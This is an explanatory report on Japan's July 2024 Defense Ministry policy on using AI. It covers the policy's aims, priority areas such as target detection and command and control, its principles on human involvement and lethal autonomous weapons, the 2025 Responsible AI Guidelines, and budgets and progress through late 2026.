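# Japan's 2024 Defense Ministry Policy on the Use of AI

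## What is the Basic Policy, and why did the ministry write it?

The Basic Policy on Promoting the Utilization of AI (*防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針*, 2024) is the first policy on artificial intelligence that Japan's Ministry of Defense has issued. The ministry, which administers Japan's ground, maritime and air Self-Defense Forces (SDF), published it on 2 July 2024. In 28 pages, the ministry explains where it wants to use AI, what risks it sees, and what it will have to do about data, staff and research before AI is of much use to it.

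The policy sets a direction for the ministry, but it is not a law and allots no money. In its closing sentence, the ministry hopes the text will serve as a compass for the use of AI in the ministry and the SDF, and it repeats the word on the first of its summary slides for the *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024). Defense Minister Minoru Kihara announced the policy together with a strategy for recruiting and training cyber staff, and presented both as the ministry's first guidelines of their kind (English version: *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024*, 2024). On 27 November 2026 the ministry issued a newer policy, the Defense AI Vision, as The Straits Times reported in *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026).

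### The security documents of 2022

AI had entered Japanese defence planning some eighteen months before the Basic Policy. On 16 December 2022 the cabinet approved three security documents at once, a decision that the Stimson Center, in *Revision of National Security Strategy*, describes. The Cabinet Secretariat's *National Security Strategy of Japan* (2022) sets the general principles. In the ministry's *National Defense Strategy* (2022) the government lays down the objectives of defence and the means of reaching them; this text took the place of guidelines that earlier governments had drawn up since 1976. The ministry's *Defense Buildup Program* (2022) turns the objectives into equipment, units and research projects, many of them due by fiscal 2027. (Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March.)

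The passages on AI are short and scattered. The National Defense Strategy calls unmanned assets (drones and uncrewed ground, surface and underwater vehicles) a potential "game-changer" when combined with AI and crewed equipment. The government wants the SDF to be able to control several of them at once within about ten years, with the help of systems such as AI. It also wants to use AI in command and control, the process by which commanders understand a situation, decide and direct their forces, so that Japanese commanders can decide faster and more accurately than an opponent. The Defense Buildup Program adds research on software that would analyse a commander's options in fast-changing combat, and a system that would automatically collect and analyse open-source information.

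The ministry therefore had cabinet approval to use AI well before July 2024, but it did not yet have a common account of what AI could do, which data it would need and who would look after it. In the Basic Policy, the ministry explains that several projects were already running and that it wanted to set out in one place the direction they should share.

### New ways of fighting

The ministry gives two reasons for turning to AI, both taken from the National Defense Strategy. One is that warfare is changing. The government's examples in 2022 were mass strikes by precise missiles, disinformation and other hybrid methods, attacks through space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, the use of unmanned assets, and open nuclear threats. It called the ability to respond to these a major challenge for Japan's future defence. At the July 2024 press conference, Kihara gave just two examples,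 cyberattacks and the use of AI in commanders' decisions. In his account, AI is both one of the new ways of fighting and one of the technologies the ministry hopes to use to respond to them.

The ministry points to foreign programmes to show why the matter is urgent. It writes that the United States is studying the use of AI in command and control under a programme called ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution), which is meant to combine large amounts of data from many different systems to help with situational awareness and decisions. It also writes that China has made the "intelligentization" of its forces a goal and is reportedly strengthening unmanned assets that use AI. The ministry presents the Chinese case as something others report, although the government had stated it as fact in the National Defense Strategy. It gives no figures for either country, so readers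 cannot judge from them how far behind Japan might be.

The document closes with the same worry. The ministry borrows a sentence from the National Security Strategy about a world facing a choice between hope and a future of hardship and mistrust, and applies it to itself. The ministry says it can either use AI to become an efficient organisation that shapes its own future, or fall behind and remain inefficient and set in its old ways. The Japan News, in *Japan’s Defence Ministry to use AI to search for targets* (2024), quoted only the second possibility, "an inefficient, obsolete organization".

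### A shrinking pool of recruits

The other reason is that Japan's population is falling and ageing, so the ministry argues that it must use its people more efficiently than ever. The government had already conceded in the Defense Buildup Program that there was "no prospect of an increase in the number of recruits".

Recruitment figures from the time support this. Six days after the Basic Policy appeared, the ministry announced that the SDF had hired 9,959 people in fiscal 2023, 51 percent of the 19,598 it had planned and the lowest rate on record (The Japan Times, 2024). The SDF met 69 percent of its hiring plan for permanent posts but only 30 percent for fixed-term posts.

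The published percentage fell both because fewer recruits joined and because the recruitment target rose. A year earlier, the rate had been 66 percent, with close to 1,800 more recruits, according to Nippon.com's *Japan’s Self-Defense Force Recruitment Falls Far Short of 2023 Target*. Those figures imply a target of roughly 17,800 for fiscal 2022. The fiscal 2023 intake was about 56 percent of that earlier target, which is still a sharp drop, but about a third of the published fall reflects the higher target.

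The ministry's *Challenges in Reinforcing the Human Resource Base of the SDF* (2026) reports that the SDF took in 14,187 people in fiscal 2014 and 9,724 in fiscal 2024, while applications fell from about 106,000 to about 62,000. At the end of fiscal 2024, the forces had filled 89.1 percent of their posts. They had filled 92.8 percent of posts for officers but 60.7 percent of those for privates, down from 80.7 percent in 2020. The SDF recruits mainly from people aged 18 to 32, and the ministry expects that group to shrink by about 30 percent between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2045. If hiring and departures largely followed the population, a force of about 220,000 would drop to about 130,000 over the same years. The ministry describes this as a mechanical calculation and says better pay or a change in the economy could change the result.

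Recruitment has since improved. The SDF hired 11,177 people in fiscal 2025, up 14.9 percent, according to the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Tuesday, June 16, 2026* (2026). Koizumi credited better treatment and living conditions, new career plans and the work of local recruiters. The ministry's long-term case still stands, because one good year of hiring does not increase the number of young people the SDF can recruit from.

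It is less clear how much AI can help with the shortage. The shortage is worst among privates, and the Basic Policy does not estimate how many posts AI might save, or in which ranks. It says cautiously that AI "may" become one of the technologies that help to overcome these difficulties. In the 2026 slides, the ministry looks to unmanned assets, automation of existing equipment, reorganisation, outsourcing and better recruitment to ease the shortage.

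### AI in the ministry before 2024

When it wrote the policy, the ministry was already working with AI in translation and other office tasks, cybersecurity, support for commanders' decisions, target detection and identification, responses to information warfare, maintenance and supply, and unmanned assets. These areas almost match the policy's seven priority areas, so the ministry was organizing existing work more than it was opening new fields.

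Since fiscal 2020 the ministry has also paid outside advisers to survey how other countries bring AI into defence, help with planning, and counsel the teams that run AI projects. It drew up the Basic Policy after taking advice from outside experts, according to its budget review *ＡＩ導入推進* (2025). Contractors began teaching its staff basic AI courses in fiscal 2020 and added more advanced ones for AI engineers and data analysts in fiscal 2022, as the ministry recorded in *AI導入推進に関する経費* (2023). The ministry budgeted only 70 million yen for the advisers and courses in fiscal 2023, not counting any spending on AI in weapons and command systems.

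The ministry also hired civilians as "AI and data analysts". It dates this to fiscal 2021 in the Basic Policy but to fiscal 2022 in the 2023 review. Perhaps the scheme opened in fiscal 2021 and the first analyst started in fiscal 2022. That would fit a notice of 13 May 2022, *ＡＩ・データ分析官の採用について* (2022), in which the ministry announced the appointment of a specialist from the company Modis. The specialist was to give guidance on data analysis and the use of AI and, later, to support research that might benefit the SDF.

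The ministry turned to data last, and only began building infrastructure to store training data for its AI systems in fiscal 2023. It admits in the Basic Policy that until then it had not been properly organised to use data.

### Three parts and four aims

The policy has three parts. Part 1 gives the background, the aims and a definition of AI. Part 2 opens with the expectation that AI may soon determine how battles are fought, and covers what AI can and cannot do, the areas of use and the risks. Part 3, the longest, sets out measures on data, staff, research and development, cooperation with universities and other countries, and the handling of generative AI. On its summary slides, the ministry labels the parts with the standard strategy terms "Ends", "Ways" and "Means".

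The policy's aims are administrative. The ministry wants its separate AI projects to follow a consistent strategy. It also wants the ground, maritime and air forces to share data and skilled staff, both of which are scarce. Each service has built its own information systems, and data in one are hard to use in another. The ministry hopes that explaining its thinking in public will win the understanding of Japanese citizens and make cooperation with foreign defence authorities easier. It also wants companies and research institutes to be able to predict what it will do, so that they can work with it more smoothly.

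The ministry could have aligned the projects and pooled the data with an internal order. It published the text because of its hopes about citizens, allies and suppliers, as Kihara indicated when he promised to use it to spread the ministry's views and deepen ties with the private sector and other countries. The ministry sets no measure of success for any of these aims, so it will be hard to judge whether it has met them.

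### What counts as AI, and why data matter so much

The ministry accepts that "AI" has no settled definition, but in this policy it has in mind systems that use machine learning, including generative AI. In machine learning, a computer works out rules for itself from large amounts of numbers, text, images or sound. Rule-based software instead follows explicit rules and conditions that people have written. For example, a rule-based program for watching shipping might raise an alarm whenever a vessel crosses a certain line above a certain speed. A machine-learning program would derive its own criteria from thousands of past tracks, some marked as suspicious.

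The ministry chose the narrower meaning because machine learning can handle more complex tasks than the older software but also brings new problems, such as bias from lopsided training data, and requires much stricter data management. As a result, a weapon that followed hand-written rules could do a great deal without human help and still fall outside the kind of AI that the policy is about. However, the definition is worded loosely enough that it describes the policy's focus rather than a strict boundary.

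The technical problem that matters most to the ministry's argument is domain shift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. Engineers train a model until its average error is small on examples drawn from some distribution. The error stays small in use if the inputs come from a similar distribution, but it may not if the distribution differs. A model trained to recognise ships in clear daytime images may fail in fog, or on a type of hull that was missing from the training set.

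This difficulty is worse for armed forces than for most users. The ministry says that defence data are very scarce compared with civilian data, and an opponent has good reason to act in ways that past data don't contain. The ministry concludes that it cannot treat AI in defence equipment as an ordinary hardware and software upgrade, because it also needs stored data and trained people to keep a model accurate after delivery. This is why the policy, which the ministry justifies by the future of warfare, devotes so many pages to data formats, cloud storage and training courses.

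## Where did the policy want AI used, and what limits did it set?

The ministry decided where to use AI based on the strengths and weaknesses of machine learning. Part 2 of the Basic Policy lists two weaknesses. AI's answers are less reliable in unprecedented situations, and AI cannot take in everything happening around people and identify their problem. People must first identify the problem themselves, then ask whether AI would help. The ministry warns against making the use of AI a goal in itself.

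### Five functions and four tests

Companies mostly use AI for repetitive work that requires fast processing of large amounts of data, and the ministry expects its own uses to look similar. "For convenience", it sorts what AI does in such work into five functions:

- Classification puts an input into a category, for example a radar track into "airliner" or "fighter".
- Anomaly detection picks out inputs that break the usual pattern, such as a ship far from its normal route.
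- Regression predicts a number. The ministry's example is sales of a product, estimated from the season, temperature and weather.
- Natural language processing works on text and speech, as in translation.
- Optimisation of behaviour relies on reinforcement learning. A program tries out actions in some environment, receives rewards for them, and learns which behaviour brings the largest total reward.

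From these functions and the two weaknesses, the ministry derives four tests. Work suits AI if:

1. people have identified the problem to overcome;
2. a correct answer exists, or at least one that seems correct;
3. one of the five functions can solve the problem;
4. the ministry can secure training data of sufficient quality and quantity.

The ministry presents these as features that suitable work is likely to have. It does not name an office to apply them, and a project does not need to have them to receive funding.

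A footnote makes an exception to the fourth test for reinforcement learning, where the ministry does not necessarily have to secure training data. On its summary slides, the ministry specifies that it need not secure the data in advance. The program still learns from data, but it generates that data itself through trial and error, usually in a simulation.

### The seven priority areas

The ministry drew up the list of areas by combining the tests with its existing projects, examples from abroad and the plans of December 2022, then sorting the result by its own duties and the SDF's missions. The foreign examples came from the United States, China and Russia, which were reportedly studying combat with unmanned aircraft, tools that offer commanders options, and displays that rank targets by priority. The ministry also looked for work that already produces data daily, such as surveillance, supply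 and the response to cyberattacks.

The English names of the areas in the table come from the *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on Artificial Intelligence* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025).

| Area | Task for AI | Input data | Intended gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and identification of targets | Find and identify targets, partly on processors close to the sensor; people have done this by hand | Radar tracks, satellite and aerial images | Faster and better identification as data on targets multiply |
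| Intelligence collection and analysis | Collect material automatically, then analyse and assess it | Internet and social media content, radio signals, images | Capacity to handle very large volumes |
| Command and control | Work out courses of action, refine targeting, offer the commander draft options | Assessments based on surveillance and intelligence | Quicker decisions in complex, fast-moving combat |
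| Logistics support operations | Forecast demand for parts and maintenance, plan transport | Supply records and data on failed parts | More equipment ready for use, more efficient upkeep |
| Unmanned assets | Control the vehicle and judge what it should do | None named | More autonomous operation, teamwork with crewed equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Spot attacks by analysing behaviour; protect AI models and datasets from attack | None named, though behaviour analysis normally needs activity logs | Stronger defence of networks and of AI itself |
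| More efficient administrative works | Speed up routine office work | None named | Staff time for creative work, work that needs empathy, and difficult judgments |

The first three areas are successive steps in one process. In Part 3, the ministry envisions ground, maritime and air equipment on one network, with AI improving target detection and offering the commander options. It hopes this will shorten the time between detecting something and deciding how to respond. In other areas, it is more concerned with labour. Some of the work depends on what it calls the "master's craft" of long-serving personnel, and it expects AI to support their judgment and reduce their workload.

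The ministry also wants staff to try AI on problems outside this list if it might help. This is slightly at odds with the four tests, because a team may not know whether its data are good enough until it has run a trial. But the ministry also recommends small preliminary experiments before full development, which are a sensible way to find out.

Haruka Tomida, a ministry official writing in her own name, argues that naming the areas makes the ministry's plans more predictable and so encourages companies to take part. Her argument appears in *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Abhishek Sharma, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, expects uneven progress, with minimal use of AI in security-sensitive areas compared with administration and logistics. The ministry's own tests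 offer some support for his prediction.

### Spare parts and courses of action

The ministry does not show how the tests apply to any particular area. The following comparison of two tasks from its list is the author's analysis.

Forecasting demand for spare parts suits AI well. It is common for aircraft to stand idle because a pump is out of stock while the shelves are full of parts that nobody wants. Forecasts can be checked against the orders that units place the next quarter. If the forecast was 40 pumps and units needed 46, it was 6 short. Regression suits this task because it adjusts the forecasts ŷᵢ to minimize the average squared error over n past cases, (1/n) Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², where yᵢ is the actual demand in case i. The SDF produce the necessary records of supplies and failures in their routine work.

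A small fleet has few failures to learn from, and forecasts based on peacetime records may be wrong once aircraft fly far more often in a war, a problem known as domain shift. In peacetime, though, the task can meet all four tests, and supply officers will notice a bad forecast within months.

A commander defending a remote island might ask a system for courses of action. People have identified the problem in general terms, which is that the commander needs to decide faster than the opponent. The second test is much harder to meet because the commander carries out only one plan and never learns how the others would have turned out, since the opponent would have reacted differently to each.

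Experienced officers may also disagree about what "best" means. Suppose plan A loses two ships but holds the island, while plan B loses no ships but gives up the island for a week. If each lost ship counts as 1 and losing the island for a week counts as 3, plan A is better, with a total loss of 2 against 3. If each lost ship counts as 2 instead, plan B is better, with a total loss of 3 against 4. Officers cannot determine which weights are right from data on past battles.

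The SDF also have few precedents to draw on because they have never fought a war. The ministry expects real data on activities such as large-unit operations to be hard to obtain. It suggests holding exercises to collect data and, in the longer run, simulating operations in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real environment.

The exception for reinforcement learning matters here because a program could learn by fighting for the island thousands of times in a simulator, without an archive of real battles. It would learn to maximise its expected total reward, E[Σ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t. However, someone would have to build the simulator, including a believable opponent, and set the reward, which means deciding how many ships one week on the island is worth. The exception therefore helps with the fourth test but not with the second.

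The ministry had other reasons to include command and control. The cabinet had asked for it in 2022, and foreign forces were working on it. The ministry also wants AI only to draft options for a commander to choose from, and parts of that work pass the tests easily. For example, software can check whether the ships in a plan have enough fuel or calculate how long a convoy needs to reach port.

The technology has also advanced since 2024. In *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (2026), the Defense Science and Technology Board, which advises the ministry but does not speak for it, wrote that AI that proposes courses of action was becoming a reality. This helps with the third test, but a commander who receives a fluent plan still has no correct answer to compare it with and must rely on personal judgment far more than a supply officer does.

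### Human involvement and the civilian principles

As a general limit on all seven areas, the Basic Policy says that AI supports human judgment and that its users should bear in mind the need to ensure human involvement. The government has put this more firmly in English, telling the United Nations that "human involvement is essential when applying AI", in the words of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Neither wording requires a person to make the final decision. The Defense Ministry comes closest to requiring that in a footnote about training, which gives as an example of what every user should know that AI can invent facts and that a person needs to make the final judgment.

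The Defense Ministry took much of its thinking about risk from the civilian AI Guidelines for Business. The communications ministry and the economy ministry (METI) compiled the guidelines and, after a month of public comment, presented Version 1.0 to the government's AI Strategy Council on 19 April 2024, according to METI. The guidelines are not binding and address everyone who uses AI in their activities, including public bodies.

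In explaining human involvement, the ministry quotes the guidelines' advice to consider uses that include human judgment, instead of letting AI decide alone. In a longer excerpt a few pages later, the same advice appears under fairness and calls for human judgment "at an appropriate time". The first quotation omits that phrase, the only reference to timing, though the ministry may have done so simply for brevity.

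The ministry takes seven main principles from the guidelines: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. Under these principles, users should guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Developers should keep systems controllable, log their inputs and outputs within reason, and make it possible to trace where data came from.

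The ministry says that the guidelines do not necessarily reflect conditions in defence, and that it would be inappropriate to apply all of them to itself and the SDF. It notes that the guidelines allow public bodies to take a different approach. This is reasonable, but the ministry does not say which parts it would set aside. Transparency is a likely one, because so much about weapons is secret, and privacy may be another, because the ministry wants to analyse social media. A company hoping to work with the ministry could not tell from the Basic Policy which rules would apply to it. MIC (the communications ministry) and METI have since revised the guidelines in *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025).

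### The law of war and lethal autonomous weapons

International humanitarian law protects civilians in war and restricts how armed forces may fight. The ministry says the law's principles apply to every weapon, including those that use new technology. It says it will "naturally" not develop or introduce equipment whose use is banned by international or domestic law. It also says it will check whether equipment with AI is legal, both during research and before introducing it. These commitments mostly restate obligations Japan already had.

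The government had been more specific two months earlier. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (2024) named the principles of distinction (between civilian and military targets), proportionality and precaution. It also proposed limits on the kinds of target an autonomous weapon may attack and on how long, where and on what scale it may operate, for example through a mechanism that switches it off. The Defense Ministry included no such limits in the Basic Policy.

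It refers instead to two international texts that Japan supports. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in February 2023, more than 60 countries backed a declaration that armed forces should use AI responsibly and in line with international law. In November 2023 Japan was among 46 countries that endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By December 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, according to the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Defense.

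The Political Declaration is not legally binding either, but it contains ten measures that are more practical than most of the Basic Policy's principles. Under these measures, senior officials should oversee AI whose failure would have grave consequences. States should also train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways.

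The ministry repeats Japan's existing position that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. Japan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament told government experts much the same in Geneva in 2019, as Associated Press' *In ‘Killer Robots’ debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* reported. The ministry's statement covers only Japan's own intentions, and it mentions development but not use. In the May 2024 paper, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs went further and argued that no country should be allowed to develop or use such weapons.

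Japan does not want to ban all lethal autonomous weapons, a term with no agreed international definition. The May 2024 paper concerns systems that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. Apart from weapons that break humanitarian law anyway, Japan would ban those that operate "completely without human involvement", with no appropriate level of human judgment and outside a responsible chain of command. A drone that chooses its own target might therefore remain acceptable if a commander had first limited where and how long it could fly and what kinds of target it could attack.

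One of the government's reasons is that weapons without any human involvement may not be able to ensure compliance with humanitarian law, "at least in the present moment". But it sees benefits in partly autonomous weapons under human command, which could reduce human error and save labour.

### What does "human involvement" leave open?

Much depends on what counts as human involvement. The lawyer Mayu Arimoto, in *軍事 AI に関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介* (2025), divides a military decision into four steps: observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. AI can help with each. She also sets out the usual levels of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve before the system acts. With a human "on the loop", the system decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", no person takes part.

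Japan rules out the last of these for lethal weapons. The Basic Policy's wording leaves open which of the other two applies. In her RSIS article, Tomida describes the ministry's approach as "human-in-the-loop", but the term does not appear in the policy, and the ministry's plans for unmanned assets are hard to reconcile with a human approving every action. The ministry wants AI to judge what a drone should do and to make drones more autonomous. If AI is only meant to support human judgment, it is unclear whose judgment it supports while a drone is flying by itself.

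The ministry also does not specify who must be involved. It could be the commander who orders an operation, the operator at the screen or the engineer who set the system's limits months earlier. That person's rank, training and authority to refuse would make a difference.

The policy warns of automation bias but sets no minimum time for human review, which is perhaps its most serious omission. An operator with four seconds to confirm a target and a staff officer with an hour to study it are both involved, but only the staff officer has much chance of catching a mistake. The Defense Ministry wants AI in command and control to speed up decisions, so there will be pressure to spend less time checking. The policy also does not specify what information the person must have, whereas Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs requires that commanders and operators have "sufficient information" about a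 weapon to exercise judgment.

There is still a good case for general wording. The Foreign Ministry argues that what counts as "meaningful" involvement depends on the weapon's characteristics and performance and on the situation, and will change with technology. It adds that states use "control", "judgment" and "supervision" in several senses, and it would prefer that they agree on the principle first. The Basic Policy also covers far more than weapons. A rule strict enough for an attack on a ship would make no sense for a translation program, and a cyber defence system that waited for approval before blocking each intrusion would often act too late. Precise public rules about who approves an attack, and how quickly, might also help an opponent.

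These arguments justify different rules for different uses, but they do not explain why the ministry gave none, even as examples. It could, for instance, have required human approval before any lethal attack and only human supervision for blocking malicious software. It left the detail on weapons research to guidelines that appeared in June 2025, under which its own officials screen projects, as The Japan Times noted. By November 2026 the ministry had strengthened the principle to "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", in the translation carried by The Straits Times. It had still not decided at which stage of which missions people would supervise AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針* (2026).

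## What did the policy promise, by when, and what has been done?

The Basic Policy sets almost no deadlines. In Part 3, the ministry promises to take stock of its data, agree on common formats, move its systems to a shared cloud, train staff and write rules for research, but gives no completion dates. Each information system is to move to the cloud when it is due for replacement, which is the closest the policy comes to a timetable. The firm dates that accompanied the policy in July 2024 come from other plans.

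### Dates from other plans

On the same day as the Basic Policy, the ministry issued a strategy for cyber staff. It covers defining the skills the SDF need, recruiting, training, managing careers, and building links with companies and universities to support the other four. The ministry set a date, fiscal 2025, for two measures. It announced that the Ground Self-Defense Force would open an entrance exam category for cyber work, so that future commanders could build a career in the field from the day they joined. The force would also expand the cyber course at its High Technical School, which takes students of high-school age, from 30 students to 60. The ministry was also considering easier fitness standards for cyber staff, according to Asian Military Review's *SDF will open up positions for candidates of cyber defense personnel*.

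Other dates come from the 2022 Defense Buildup Program and from research projects with set years. In the program, the government planned cyber units of about 4,000 people by fiscal 2027. The Ministry of Defense's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) includes four such research projects.

| Plan | Fiscal year | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New cyber exam category | 2025 | No published intake |
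| Cyber course with 60 students | 2025 | No published enrolment |
| Cyber units of about 4,000 people | 2027 | Target for numbers partly reached by March 2026 |
| Long-endurance underwater vehicle | 2019–2024 | Research period over; no published result |
| AI for unmanned aircraft | 2022–2027 | Not yet due |
| Unmanned ground vehicle system | 2025–2027 | Not yet due |
| Unmanned surface vessel for combat support | 2024–2030 | Still in development in April 2026 |

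The public record therefore does not confirm that the ministry met either of the fiscal 2025 dates. In slides from March 2026, the ministry says it is reaching its target for the size of the cyber units "to a certain degree", but gives no headcount. It says the next plan should focus on quality, especially skills in AI, data and cloud computing. The ministry wants 20 million yen in fiscal 2027 for equipment and related needs for the High Technical School's cyber course, so the course is still running.

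The ministry also reported in March 2026 that the Defense Buildup Program as a whole was roughly on schedule. The program is mostly missiles, ships, aircraft and buildings, so the statement is weak evidence about progress on AI.

### Data, cloud and staff

The next table compares the Basic Policy's own commitments with what the ministry has made public since.

| Commitment | Date in the policy | Position in late 2026 |
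|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for research on equipment with AI | None | In force since June 2025 |
| Data inventory and common formats | None | Inventory still a first priority in November 2026; no published results |
| Shared cloud | None, except that systems move when due for replacement | A direction in March 2026; an unpriced budget request in August 2026 |
| Data governance | None | Roles assigned in the policy itself; no published account of results |
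| Three levels of staff training | None | Money for courses in fiscal 2025; request for new teaching in fiscal 2027; no published totals |
| Civilian hiring | None | Still an aim; no published count of hires since the policy |
| Generative AI | None | A team working on it by June 2026; no published figures on use |

The inventory matters most because the other data measures depend on it. The ministry wants staff to tag data when they create them and to enter the tags in a catalogue, so that others can find out what exists and where. Without a catalogue, data in a shared cloud would be hard to find. The ministry also needs the catalogue before it can decide which data the ground, maritime and air forces need to share, and in what format.

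More than two years later, the ministry's Defense AI Vision of November 2026 still listed the data inventory as a first priority. The ministry may have made progress by then, since an inventory needs updating as long as units keep producing data. But it has not published what share of its data it has catalogued, so outsiders cannot tell whether progress has been slow or has not begun.

The cloud is meant to support a cycle, described in the Basic Policy, in which a system collects new data in use, and specialists analyse the data, retrain the model and send the improved version back to the units. This is how the ministry plans to deal with domain shift. By March 2026 the ministry preferred a hybrid cloud, which combines its own servers with commercial services. Its own servers are easier to customise and control, while commercial ones are easier to expand for heavy AI processing and quicker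 to bring into use.

The ministry gave existing officials new governance duties. The head of its Defense Buildup Planning Bureau took on the role of chief data officer without the title, an office in the bureau's cyber division plans measures for the whole ministry, and a project office for each information system carries them out. This arrangement is based on an internal directive from July 2011. It cost little and could start at once, but the policy gives no sign of extra staff or new powers to make the services hand over their data.

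The training plan covers three groups. Ordinary users need basic knowledge of AI and statistics. Data specialists and AI engineers should be able to program, for example in Python, and talk to companies on equal terms. Project leaders should know the AI systems in their own unit and take good practice with them to new postings. The ministry was already running courses for all three groups. The new part is a request for 500 million yen, plus a sum not yet fixed, to begin teaching data and AI at the Ground SDF's signals and cyber school in fiscal 2027.

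Work on generative AI also began before the policy. On 8 April 2024 the ministry asked companies that had worked on its information systems how they would adapt generative AI models to particular tasks, keep them secure and maintain them, and what this would cost. Their answers were due on 14 June, more than two weeks before the Basic Policy appeared. By June 2026 the ministry had an AI transformation ("AX") team led by an official named Yoshida. The defence minister said then that the team would bring AI and other digital tools into daily work, to reduce staff workloads and free staff for tasks that people ought to do.

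### The Responsible AI Guidelines

The ministry has clearly kept one promise. Defense Minister Gen Nakatani announced the Responsible AI Guidelines on 6 June 2025, eleven months after the Basic Policy. He said in the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025) that they are meant to manage risk across the ministry's research and development and to let companies know what to expect if they take part.

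The guidelines cover a project from the first concept to the end of development and apply in principle to prototypes that use machine learning. They have three steps.

The ministry first classifies the equipment. If the AI's output does not affect any function in the system with destructive power, the equipment is low-risk. For low-risk equipment, the project team checks its own work at ordinary progress meetings, and neither of the two formal reviews applies. For example, software that recognises ships in a camera image is presumably low-risk if it only alerts a sailor on lookout, but the project has to go through a legal and policy review if the software helps to aim a gun.

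This review takes place before the project starts. A panel that includes legal experts or specialist legal departments examines the concept to judge whether the weapon could be used lawfully, for instance whether it could attack only military targets and whether there are measures to prevent excessive harm to civilians. The panel also checks whether the concept provides for an appropriate level of human judgment within a responsible chain of command. If the concept fails, the ministry stops the project. If it passes, the equipment counts as high-risk and moves on to a technical review.

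The technical review happens several times, for example before the project starts, before approval of the design, before testing and before use. Officials with expertise in AI judge the prototype on seven points:

- human responsibility
- the operator's understanding of the system
- fairness
- verifiability and transparency
- reliability and effectiveness
- safety
- compliance with the law

They may consult outside experts if they need to. An annex suggests 14 tools from a collection that the US Department of Defense published. One is a nine-question test of how much people trust a system, and another detects when incoming data have drifted from the training data.

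The guidelines are much more concrete than the Basic Policy. Reviewers must ask, for instance, whether operators can intervene at an appropriate time and to an appropriate degree, and whether the design discourages them from relying too much on the machine. However, the guidelines still set no numerical standard for "appropriate". A project that fails the legal and policy review ends, but the ministry does not say what happens to one that fails the technical review. Presumably the team would have to fix the fault, though the ministry might consider cancelling the project if the fault persisted.

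It is not clear whether the ministry has reviewed any project. It names none in the guidelines, and no public record shows a project passing or failing. Its English summary lists the four research projects in the table above as examples of equipment with AI, not as completed reviews. At least three began before June 2025, too early to have been reviewed before they started. For work already under way, the ministry decides case by case how far to apply the guidelines. Some secrecy is reasonable, because the result of a review could reveal what a weapon can do. But the ministry could publish the number of reviews and cancelled projects without naming any project.

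Another gap concerns software that advises commanders. A program that recommends targets but controls no weapon might count as low-risk, because the test refers to destructive functions within the system. If the ministry bought the program ready-made instead of developing a prototype, the guidelines might not apply at all. The Basic Policy's general promise to check that equipment is legal before introducing it would still apply, but the detailed questions about operators and reliability would be optional.

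### Advisers and courses

The ministry's small programme for outside AI advisers and staff courses had a budget of about 118 million yen in fiscal 2025, up from 70 million two years earlier. In a public review of the programme, the ministry asked reviewers how it should use AI given the risks, how it should recruit and train people, and whether it was measuring the programme properly.

To track the programme's activity, the ministry counts how often it receives advice and how many people attend courses. To track results, it counts the AI projects carried out each year and surveys trainees on how much their knowledge and skills have improved. The project count doesn't measure whether anyone uses the resulting tools or how much time they save. In the long term, the ministry hopes to expand AI in the seven priority areas and strengthen the organisation behind it, but it has set no indicator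 for either.

The ministry could easily find better measures, such as comparing forecasting errors before and after a supply system adopts AI, or checking six months after a course how many trainees use what they learned. Its review slides contain the questions but not the reviewers' conclusions, so they do not show whether the reviewers accepted the existing indicators.

### SHIELD and the fiscal 2027 request

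In the fiscal 2026 budget, the government set aside 100.1 billion yen for unmanned assets, roughly 850 times the cost of the advisers and courses. The ministry plans to use these assets to build SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense), a layered coastal defence system, within fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028. The money pays for drones and other vehicles, but the ministry does not say how much of it goes to software that lets them act by themselves, so the total does not show how much is spent on AI.

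Three further systems are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the ministry asked for them in its budget request for fiscal 2027:

- A decision-support system for the joint operations command would combine and analyse data, show commanders the current situation and help select targets. The ministry wants to use existing foreign technology to get it quickly, while strengthening Japanese technology.
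- An "AI orchestrator" would manage several AI models and choose among them according to how difficult and how secret a task is. It might, for example, send a routine translation to one model and a classified assessment to another.
- A high-security "sovereign" cloud would hold the data, with safeguards for Japan's control over them.

None of the three has a cost figure yet. The government was revising the three security documents, so the ministry left the costs of projects that might depend on the revision to later budget talks. Smaller AI projects have cost figures, though most may still rise. These figures include 300 million yen for software that forecasts demand for supplies and 9.7 billion yen for a drone that would fly with Japan's next fighter and make decisions autonomously.

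The ministry has received some drones, including two types of unmanned aircraft in March 2025, but it does not say how much AI they use. SHIELD has a budget and a completion date, but the ministry's slides do not show how much of the money is under contract or how much equipment has reached units. Across the whole Defense Buildup Program, budgets up to fiscal 2026 provide for 81 percent of the planned 43.5 trillion yen in contracts, but that figure does not separate out AI. The decision-support system, the orchestrator and the new cloud have only been requested.

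### How much did the policy change?

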